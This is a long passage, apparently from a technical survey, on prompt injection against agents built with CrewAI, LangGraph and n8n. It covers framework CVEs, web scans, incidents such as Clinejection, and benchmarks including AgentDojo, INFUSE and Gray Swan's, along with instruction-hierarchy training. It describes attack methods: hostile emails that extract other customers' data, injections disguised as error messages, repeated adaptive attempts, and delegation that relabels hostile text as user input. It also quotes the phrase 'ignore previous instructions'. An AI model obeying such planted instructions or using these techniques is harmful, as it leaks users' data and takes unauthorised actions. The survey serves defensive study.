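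CrewAI first planned smaller changes, such as blocking the missing module and showing clearer warnings. In a statement dated 20 May 2026, it said it had removed the Code Interpreter Tool and the weaker sandbox, and that developers should use an external sandbox instead. It also added checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools, although developers can turn these checks off with a setting. CrewAI considers all four vulnerabilities fixed in current releases.

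The advisory contains an older passage stating that no complete patch is available. The vendor's statement is newer and more specific, so that passage is probably out of date. However, the CERT Coordination Center does not report testing the fixes itself. Developers using an old release remain exposed.

Since CrewAI's fix, agents on current releases no longer have a built-in tool that can give an attacker control of the server. This is a more dependable improvement than adding another warning to the prompt. The fix doesn't make models better at recognising hostile instructions, so an agent could still be misled by a false statement in an email or misuse another tool.

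### Flaws in LangGraph and n8n that need no obedient model

Other serious flaws in agent frameworks are ordinary software bugs. Attackers can exploit them whether or not the model follows hostile instructions, because the vulnerable code runs before the model or without it.

CVE-2025-64439 is a vulnerability in how LangGraph loads checkpoints. In one of the formats for saved data, LangGraph could rebuild Python objects from a description in the checkpoint. An attacker who got a malicious description into the saved data could make the application run code when it loaded the checkpoint. Version 3.0 of LangGraph's checkpoint package fixed this. CVE-2025-67644 is an SQL injection vulnerability in the package that stores checkpoints in an SQLite database.

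A hostile email in a checkpoint is a different kind of threat, since LangGraph correctly restores it as text and it does harm only if the model acts on it. No update to the checkpoint package could prevent this, because the package is working as intended.

n8n had a comparable bug in its expressions. According to CVE-2025-68613, a logged-in user could write an expression that escaped from n8n's restrictions and ran code with the permissions of the n8n server. The attacker needed an account but no language model. This would be especially damaging on a server that stores credentials for many connected services. Version 1.122.0 contains a fix.

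The fix doesn't protect a workflow that pastes a form field into the system message, because n8n is evaluating the expression as intended. The developer has to change the workflow.

If a security advisory describes an ordinary bug, the shop can usually fix it by installing the patched version. If it describes an attack that depends on the model, the shop also has to check what the agent reads and which tools it has, as CrewAI's users had to do before CrewAI removed the code interpreter.

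### Injected instructions on live websites

Scans of workflows show what attackers could do but not what people are already trying, so researchers have also searched the web for instructions aimed at AI systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They looked for 3,963 typical phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches to exclude articles and tutorials about prompt injection.

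Researchers confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl sample, only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites) contained a confirmed injection. Most of the injected text was repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all cases.

Many of these instructions are attempts by website owners to control how AI systems use their pages. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by asking an AI system to include a certain word in its reply. The largest group, almost 8,900, was meant to disrupt the visiting system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Around 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, website or person. An instruction could belong to more than one group.

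Only 13 injections tried to steal data, and nine of those asked for the system prompt. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database's tables. Khodayari and colleagues concluded from the wording that both kinds mainly targeted customer-support agents. This is an inference about the injection writers' intent, but it matches the running example, since a support agent often has access to customer records and internal systems.

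Many of the instructions would never reach the model in a typical agent. More than half were in HTTP headers, which a web server sends along with a page, and a web tool that returns only the page's text leaves the headers out.

#### How often models complied

In a separate test, Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages that contained injections. The models received the pages in four forms. Compliance with the injections peaked at 8%, for smaller models given plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the form preserved the page's structure.

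The likely reason is that markup helps a model distinguish a hidden comment or metadata from the main text. These trials suggest that n8n's option to convert a web page into plain text, which veganmosfet used in the attack on the mock pump, can make an injection more likely to work.

The rates come from testing crude instructions found on real websites, on a task that only involved writing a summary, so they don't show that a determined attacker would succeed less than 8% of the time. In the demonstrations by veganmosfet and joe-b-security, blunt commands failed, but text that looked like an error message or a company notice succeeded. A search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would miss most text of that kind, so it finds the least convincing attacks most easily.

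#### Google's scan and its trend

Google also searched Common Crawl, which provides monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for typical prompt injection phrases. Gemini classified the results, and researchers then reviewed them by hand. They found pranks, attempts to influence AI search results, instructions for better summaries, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One page tried to send AI visitors to a second page that never finished loading.

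A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete files. Google described these attempts as simple and found few signs that attackers were using the more advanced techniques security researchers had published in 2025. However, detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could be a modest increase in a small total. Three months is also too short to establish a lasting trend.

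A second team, at the security company Forcepoint, found similar activity. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint thought that the same templates appearing on several domains pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues' results suggest that at least some of the repetition could come from website owners copying standard text to deter AI systems. In their data, one template, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase, appeared on 1,018 hosts.

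These scans cover only one path into an agent. Common Crawl does not contain private emails, support tickets, shared documents or most social media. An attacker who wanted another customer's order would email the shop, and no scan of public websites would detect that. The number of injections on the web is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers target support agents.

### Confirmed incidents

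The scans found injection attempts on websites, but they do not show whether any deployed agent obeyed one. A confirmed flaw in a workflow also does not prove that anyone has exploited it. Vendors responded to Fendley and colleagues' reports with bug bounties and fixes, which confirms that the flaws were real, but only the researchers are known to have used those attacks.

Wang, Hou and colleagues describe two earlier reports by security companies on attacks against GitHub workflows. In one, PromptPwnd, Aikido documented cases in which hostile issues or proposed code changes could reach agents that were able to run commands or edit a repository. Attackers could then leak secrets or make unauthorised changes. This description alone shows that the workflows were at risk, but not that anyone stole secrets from them.

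The other report, by Snyk, analyses Clinejection, an attack named after the coding agent Cline. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack began when an agent processed instructions in an issue. The attacker combined this with cache poisoning, planting harmful files in storage that later jobs reuse. The attack reached the release workflow through the cache and made it possible to publish a package without authorisation.

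Clinejection shows why examining only the agent's own permissions is not enough. The agent and the release process were in separate workflows but shared storage. Similarly, if the shop's support agent could write to a folder that the shop's payment software reads, an injected instruction might reach that software even though the agent has no direct access to it.

This evidence is secondhand, and Wang, Hou and colleagues do not report how many people installed a harmful package or what they lost. It supports the claim that prompt injection can be the first step in an attack on a real software project, but it can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen.

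Some successful attacks may also go unnoticed. If the support agent emails one customer's details to another, the log shows only an ordinary lookup and reply. The shop might find out only when the affected customer complains, and even then it could mistake the attack for a model error.

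## Benchmarks of how often agents obey injected instructions

The available figures for how often agents obey injected instructions come from benchmarks, which are sets of test cases that researchers can run on many models. Incident reports can't provide these rates because some successful attacks go unnoticed. Each benchmark case pairs a legitimate task with an injected one. For the support agent, the legitimate task might be to tell a customer when a parcel will arrive, and the injected task, contained in the customer's email, might be to send the details of somebody else's order. After the run, the tester checks whether the customer received a correct answer and whether the agent sent the other order's details.

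A benchmark needs both checks because an agent that ignored all email would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless to the shop. An agent can also complete both the user's task and the injected one in the same run.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, is the most common benchmark. It has four simulated environments: an office workspace with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each environment contains made-up data and between 11 and 28 tools that read or change it. Changes last for the rest of the run, so an agent that deletes an email can't read it later.

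The benchmark pairs each user task with every injected task in the same environment. In one workspace pair, the user asks how many appointments they have that day, while the attacker wants the agent to email a security code to an outside address.

| Environment | User tasks | Injected tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
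| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to 949 cases. The 320 additional cases are the number that eight new injected tasks would produce if each were paired with all 40 workspace tasks.

A test case runs as follows.

1. The environment's data contains placeholders in places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. AgentDojo fills them with the attack text, which states the injected task and adds wording meant to make the agent carry it out.
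2. The agent receives the user's request and calls tools until it has finished.
3. Short programs compare the environment before and after the run. They check, for example, whether an email containing the security code went to the attacker's address.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote these checks in ordinary code because an injection that hijacks the agent could also fool a model acting as the judge.

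AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user task without any harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the injected task.

A model can have a low attack success rate without resisting injections. In AgentDojo's original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often tried the attacker's task but failed at it. AgentDojo therefore also runs each injected task on its own, as an ordinary user request, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the agent fails at the ordinary request too, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resists injections.

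The rates from 2024 are out of date, but they show how much an attack's wording can matter. Debenedetti and colleagues' standard attack on GPT-4o addressed both the model and the user by name, and it succeeded in 47.7% of cases. Omitting the names lowered the rate only to 45.8%, but getting either name wrong lowered it to about 23%.

Two other early benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, are still in use. InjecAgent, also from 2024, gives the model a single simulated tool result containing an injection and tests whether the model acts on it. The model does not have to plan a task or decide which tool to call first. Agent Security Bench covers a wider range of attacks and defences, but Nguyen and colleagues note that its agents follow scripted steps. Both are cheaper to run than AgentDojo but less similar to a real workflow.

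### New attacks on an old benchmark

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, used AgentDojo in January 2025 to test how well benchmark scores predict a model's resistance to a determined attacker. It tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the most resistant models on the benchmark. That model is long out of date, but the experiments still help in interpreting newer results.

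CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using some of the workspace tasks, then tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest attack that was already public had succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the workflow.

CAISI also added more damaging injected tasks, such as running a program from an unknown web address, sending out all of a user's cloud files, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried out all three kinds.

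An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. CAISI examined five injected tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%. Running a malicious script often succeeded and could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Stealing the files worked less often but would do far more damage than the harmless email. For the shop, a 5% chance of leaking customers' addresses would matter more than a 50% chance of sending a rude reply.

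### Repeated attempts

CAISI then tried each of the five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Model output is partly random, so an email that fails once can succeed on a later attempt.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1% and k = 100, this is about 63%. An agent that resisted 99% of hostile emails would probably still leak an order to someone who sent 100 of them, which costs almost nothing.

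In practice, attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

The main reason is that some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a benchmark has 100 cases and an average success rate of 1% on the first attempt. If every case has the same 1% chance each time, 100 attempts per case will succeed at least once in about 63 cases. If one case always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the first-attempt average is still 1%, but 100 attempts per case will succeed in only one case. Real benchmarks are somewhere in between. CAISI's results fit this explanation, since 25 independent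 attempts, each with a 57% chance of success, would almost never all fail.

Dependence can also help the attacker. The formula assumes that p stays the same, but an attacker can learn from each failure and write a better email. Fendley and colleagues' tool JAW revised its attack texts this way against GitHub workflows. The same text may also work on many targets, because thousands of businesses could be using the same model with similar templates.

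For these reasons, measuring the attack success rate after many attempts is more useful than calculating it from the rate for one attempt. The measured rate still depends on who made the attempts and whether they could adapt.

### AgentDyn and INFUSE

AgentDojo's tasks are short and mostly predictable, and two benchmarks from 2026 try to improve on them. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks about shopping, GitHub projects and daily life that all require such a change. Paired with injected tasks, these make 560 cases. The tasks take about seven steps on average, compared with three and a half in AgentDojo.

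Each AgentDyn task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. An agent that ignored every instruction in tool results would fail these tasks, although it could score well on AgentDojo. Several defences that score well on AgentDojo prevented nearly all legitimate work on AgentDyn.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, carried out 20.6% of AgentDyn's injected tasks without added defences. Li and colleagues used a standard attack text from AgentDojo that they believe many newer models have been trained on. They describe their attacks as relatively weak against the newest models, so low rates on AgentDyn would not show that those models are safe.

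They also told the agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation, because otherwise they often stopped to ask. This instruction makes the benchmark easier to run but removes a check that a real workflow might have.

AgentDyn restricts where an attacker can write more than AgentDojo does. On a web page, it puts the hostile text only in an advertising banner, since the owner of an honest website would not attack its visitors. This restriction is reasonable for web pages but less relevant to the support agent, because a stranger can write an entire email.

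#### INFUSE and its surfaces

INFUSE, an October 2026 benchmark of command-line agents, combines 40 legitimate tasks, such as repairing software or setting up a server, with 56 attacks. The average attack success rate was 19.6%. The attacks fall into five categories: stealing data, changing data without permission, gaining extra privileges, damaging a system or its safeguards, and installing harmful software. Nguyen and colleagues ran each suitable combination of model, task and attack once, so the results are success rates for a single attempt.

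INFUSE classifies the places where an injection can appear, which it calls surfaces, in two ways. The first lists five kinds of place where the attacker plants the text, such as a file name or an archive. The second lists 12 types of input through which the agent encounters text during a run. Five of these exist before the run starts, including ordinary files and a project's history, and the other seven arise during it, including error messages, logs and files the agent has produced.

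Testers need separate lists of where instructions are planted and how they reach the model, because text can move. An attacker might plant an instruction in a configuration file that the agent never opens, but a program could read the file and print the instruction in an error message. A tester who recorded only the file would miss that route. Summaries and saved memories in CrewAI, LangGraph and n8n can move text in the same way.

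INFUSE checks whether an attack succeeded in two ways. A judge model reads the record of the run and decides whether the injection influenced the agent's actions, and code looks for concrete traces such as a changed password file. The code found successful attacks in 15.4% of runs, and the judge found them in 19.6%. Nguyen and colleagues also had people label a sample of 219 runs. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had obeyed the injection, which suggests that the true rate could be higher, but the sample deliberately included many difficult cases.

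The lowest rate in INFUSE, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading. Nguyen and colleagues warn that many of its runs ended early at a spending limit, and the code-based check put its rate at 11.4%. GPT-5 obeyed 26.3% of the injections, often because it treated them as necessary steps in the user's task. It still completed the legitimate task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would usually have seen nothing wrong. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the attacks.

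### Rates for current models

Model developers now publish injection results in system cards, documents that describe the tests they ran on a new model. Many use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 compared several companies' models on it. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the following rates for attackers who had up to 15 attempts.

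| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With one attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. These rates are far below those for Opus 4.5, but the test versions may differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The Opus 4.5 comparison also included Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose rates were as high as 92%.

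The figures for OpenAI, Google and Meta in these comparisons come from Anthropic's publications. Gray Swan's role makes them more credible than purely internal results, but Anthropic still chose which comparisons to publish. Competitors' products may also have safeguards outside the model that such tests leave out.

#### The setting and the safeguards

The success rate of injection attacks on the same model can vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

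Opus 5 did much better in a web browser. In Anthropic's own software, no attack on its browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2% even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, which they are not, because real attackers can look for weaknesses that the testers did not think of. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

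Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use. These results are compatible because a model can become better at ignoring injected instructions while becoming more willing to do what its user wants.

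A shop that answers thousands of emails may choose a smaller model to save money. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of one such model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 was about as resistant as Anthropic's largest models to adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a graphical interface. Most of the tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production.

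That choice makes the results more relevant to developers who use CrewAI, LangGraph or n8n. Their workflows usually call a model through its API and may not get the protections built into the model developer's own applications. The 0% rate for browser agents is less useful to them because it comes from Anthropic's own software.

These rates may soon be out of date. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* already reviews the system card of a newer Anthropic model. Models are clearly becoming more resistant, at least at Anthropic, but attackers still succeed against some current models with only a few attempts. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition in 2026 that produced more than 8,000 successful attacks and in which attackers beat all 13 models tested, including leading models with defences in place.

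### Benchmark scores and framework workflows

Most benchmarks use their own agent loop and label tool output correctly. An n8n workflow that pastes an email into the user message uses a different loop and labels the email as user input, so a model's low rate of obeying injected instructions on AgentDojo may not carry over to that workflow.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) showed that an injected instruction's position can greatly affect how often a model obeys it. They used AgentDojo to test 13 models with identical attack texts, placed either in a tool's result or in its description. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed 8.8% of the attacks in tool results and 74.6% of those in descriptions, while GPT-4.1 obeyed 54.9% in results and 6.8% in descriptions.

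The models' safety ranking also depended on where the injection was placed, with 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models swapping order between tool results and tool descriptions. A team that chose a model by its ranking on tool results could therefore choose badly if its main risk came from tool descriptions. For most models, however, testing only tool results did not hide a much larger risk. The median difference between a model's rate for tool results and the higher of its two rates was 1.4 percentage points, though a few extreme cases raised the average to 9.1.

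Sakib and colleagues did not put the attacks in the user message, so their results can't show how much worse the n8n workflow would be. Models would probably obey injected instructions more often in the user message because of their training on roles. A reliable figure would require testing the same attacks there.

The agent loop can also change the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had succeeded in INFUSE's simple command-line loop, this time in Claude Code and Codex, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second attempt in the original loop too, so the software is probably not the only cause of the difference. Still, a model's score in one loop is a weak predictor of its score in another, and CrewAI's text-based loop differs considerably from AgentDojo's native tool calls.

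AgentDojo starts each case with a fresh conversation. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection could tell an agent to wait until a later request gives it the right tools. The benchmark did not test this, but it could happen in an n8n session with memory or a LangGraph run that resumes from a checkpoint. AgentDojo's scores also do not cover hand-overs between agents.

The shop can test its own workflow with AgentDojo's method. It could write 20 ordinary customer emails and five injected tasks, then pair each email with each task to make 100 cases. It could run these through a copy of the workflow that uses made-up orders and a mailbox that can't send external email, then use code to check the replies for another customer's details. The shop should run each case several times and rewrite the attacks that fail, because a single pass with public attack texts would understate the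 risk, as CAISI found the original 11% did.

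## Training models to rank instructions by source

Model developers try to lower these success rates by training models to give some message roles more authority than others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed this order of authority. It compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine, because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. Willison (2024) called the paper by far the most detailed on prompt injection he had seen from OpenAI.

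### The original proposal

Wallace and colleagues ranked the system message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output and tool results. A model that ignored everything below the top level would be useless, so they distinguished aligned lower-level instructions, which share the goals and rules of the higher-level ones, from misaligned instructions, which oppose them or are unrelated to them. If the system message sets up a bot that sells cars, a request to speak Spanish is aligned, while a demand to sell a car for a dollar or a question about the Navier-Stokes equation is misaligned. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

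For aligned instructions, the researchers had a language model write requests with several parts, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them up. They spread the parts across different roles and trained the target model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction.

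In tasks such as translation or summarising, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction inside the text as misaligned, and they did the same for instructions in tool results. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train a second model to plant misleading instructions in search results. The target model learned to answer as if those instructions were absent.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version trained without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to attacks improved on all their main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than a browser. Describing the ranking in the system message, without the training, was much less effective.

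The trained model scored about as well as the other version on general capability tests, but it refused more harmless requests in two tests. One consisted of harmless questions about the system message, and the other of permitted requests that looked like jailbreaks. Both tests were designed to provoke such refusals, and Wallace and colleagues expected little effect in ordinary use. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, so these figures are out of date, but developers still train models in a similar way.

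### The current rules

OpenAI has since added a developer role between the system and user roles. According to *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, now defines a chain of command that runs from root instructions down through system, developer and user instructions, and tool results have no authority by default. Anthropic's rules for Claude contain a related order but say explicitly that it is not strict. He, Chen and colleagues caution that not every provider publishes a strict rule for resolving conflicts.

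Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express OpenAI's order as a shrinking set of acceptable replies. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role from the top. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

In the running example, the shop's system message forbids sharing another customer's details in a reply, but the hostile part of the email is an instruction to include them. No reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the instruction in the email.

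If the shop forgot to write the disclosure rule, however, the formula would require the model to honour the demand, because a reply with the other customer's details would not conflict with any instruction. The Model Spec's default is safer here, because an instruction in a tool result has no authority even when nothing contradicts it.

Even with that default, the model still has to make a difficult judgement about which parts of the email belong to the shop's task. The same email contains the customer's question about the late parcel, which the agent has to answer because the shop asked it to deal with the mail. Attackers can exploit this by making the malicious instruction look like a necessary step, which is often why GPT-5 followed injections in INFUSE.

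### OpenAI's newer training

Training a model to follow a ranking of instructions is harder than defining the ranking. A model may break a system instruction because the task is too difficult, even if it correctly identifies which instruction has priority. If another model grades the answers, the trained model may learn to produce bad answers that the grader scores highly. It may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever someone mentions a password.

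Guo and colleagues designed IH-Challenge, a public training dataset, to avoid these problems. Its tasks are simple, such as never revealing a PIN, including a certain word or writing valid JSON. Short Python programs grade the replies. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026) presents the dataset as a way to improve both resistance to prompt injection and obedience to safety rules in the system message.

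Each task has an empty slot for a lower-priority message. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails writes a message for the slot and tests it on the current version of the target model. It can revise the message within a fixed number of tries. The attacks therefore become harder to resist as the target model improves.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this dataset, with the following results. Higher scores are better.

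| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of the ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test for agents | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer instructions | 86% | 86% |
| Harmless requests in TensorTrust, a password-guarding game | 91% | 90% |
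| GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older model o1 | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score on OpenAI's internal test came from a fixed set of attacks, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who adapts. Guo and colleagues therefore paid 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks, with a bonus for each success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the trained version. When the trained model also checked its own replies for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%. The tasks involved following simple rules in a conversation, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents with tools.

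Guo and colleagues also left out the harmless requests that look forbidden. The average score for resisting attacks rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A developer could therefore make a model look more secure by teaching it to refuse more often.

### Whether models keep to the ranking

Several benchmarks test the ranking directly. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier approaches. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested whether models favour certain kinds of constraint regardless of the order of system and user messages. IHEval (2025) covers conflicts between system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool results. In its tool tasks, the testers write the tool calls and results in advance, so the model never chooses a tool. These tasks therefore resemble one step of the support agent's run more than the whole run.

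Four or five roles may also be too few for agent workflows, because an order record and a stranger's email can both be tool messages. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether models can follow an order with many more levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, with 42.7% of answers correct. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, even though OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with only two levels, such as protecting the system prompt. Human checks suggest that at least 80% was attainable. A developer who defines extra levels of trust in the prompt therefore can't assume that the model will follow them.

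*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes training a model on a five-level instruction hierarchy, with heavier penalties for violations near the top. A tool result that overrode a platform's safety rules would therefore count as a more serious failure than a violation lower in the hierarchy.

An instruction's position also affects whether models follow it, independent of its role. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested this in almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, every model usually followed the first one. When they were in separate messages, Qwen models often followed the later one. Only gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models, followed a policy at the start of the system message in most cases where later text conflicted with it.

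In tasks that involved tools or writing files, every model followed the policy less often when it came first in the system message than when the same text came first in a labelled user message. The role may not explain the whole difference, because the chat templates put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so changing the policy's role also changed its position relative to them. The instructions were also short and artificial. Still, a developer who runs an open model should test whether it gives the system message its intended priority.

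### The support email under each label

The ranking protects a workflow only as far as the role labels are correct. The cases below show how the ranking treats the same hostile email under each of the four labels that CrewAI, LangGraph and n8n can give it.

- **Tool:** The email has no authority of its own. The model should answer the question about the parcel and ignore the instruction to send another customer's details.
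- **User:** The model should treat the instruction as a genuine request, then refuse it because it breaks the disclosure rule. The shop is protected only against requests that its system message rules out. If the email instead told the agent to add a link to every reply, the model might find no conflict.
- **Assistant:** Current rules give little guidance. Wallace and colleagues ranked the model's own output above tool results, but the order that Guo and colleagues use has no place for it. The model may treat the instruction as part of its own earlier plan.
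- **System:** The instruction has the same rank as the disclosure rule, so the ranking can't decide between them. Guo and colleagues told the model that checks replies that the later of two equal instructions takes priority. By that rule, an attacker whose text came after the disclosure rule would win.

The advice to developers has also changed. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues recommended putting the developer's task in the system message and third-party text in the user message. An n8n workflow that pastes in an email works this way. This made sense for tasks such as summarising, where they had trained the model to treat user text as data. But the support agent's task is open-ended, and for such tasks they trained the model to follow reasonable user requests.

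#### Experiments that change only the role

In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the same text has different labels. They built a customer chatbot for a water bottle shop and added a hostile review to a product page, with instructions to search for a competitor's products and show them to the customer. When a customer asked about the product, the chatbot retrieved the review, and the researchers varied where its text went in the model's input.

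The table shows how often the attack succeeded across 11 models, with ten runs per model. The strict system prompt told the chatbot not to perform tasks unrelated to its role.

| Location of the hostile review | Basic system prompt | Strict system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool message | 13% | 6% |
| Assistant message | 15% | 10% |
| User message | 31% | 38% |
| End of the system prompt | About 40% | About 35% |

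The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the comparison supports the concern about n8n workflows that paste emails into the prompt. With the strict prompt, the attack succeeded about six times as often in a user message as in a tool message. Both messages came directly after the customer's question, so position can't explain the gap. The text at the end of the system prompt came earlier in the input, so position could have affected that result.

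Results also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never obeyed the review in a tool, assistant or user message, but it did so in nine of ten runs when the review was at the end of the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable there because they are better at following instructions in the system prompt. If so, inserting a form field into n8n's system message could become more dangerous as models improve.

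The assistant label did little harm in that test, but its effect seems to depend on the attack. In another test, Kaya and colleagues put instructions for an unrelated coding task into the conversation. With the basic system prompt, the models did the task in 59% of runs when the instructions were in an assistant message and 10% when they were in a user message. The first test therefore offers only limited reassurance about CrewAI's text-based loop.

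Kaya and colleagues also examined 17 real plugins that add chatbots to websites. Fifteen could read text from the website, including text written by customers. Seven put that text in a system message, and only one used the tool role. The researchers also checked 100 online shops and found 13 with chatbots that could repeat details from customer reviews, so those shops' customers could already supply text to the model.

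Newer evidence from He and colleagues concerns coding agents. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, read a project file containing a request to start a server that would let outsiders run commands. It inspected the server, recognised the danger and refused. When the main agent instead delegated the request to a second agent, Codex put the request in a user message, and the second agent started the server. The model that automatically reviews permissions made the same kind of mistake by taking the user label as proof that the user had approved the action.

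Across six coding agents, attacks that moved from a tool result to a user message succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. Earlier kinds of attack that stayed in tool results achieved none of 13 harmful goals in Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. The attacks that moved also reached a second agent, which started with a new conversation and lacked the first agent's knowledge of where the request came from, so the role was not the only difference. But the same two changes occur together in CrewAI when a manager delegates a task, and often in n8n when one agent's answer becomes another's prompt, so their combined effect matters more for these workflows than the effect of the role alone.

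### Forged roles

An attacker can also try to make the model misread the label without changing it, for example by putting text in a tool result that imitates the start of a new user message. The model may then treat what follows as a request from the user.

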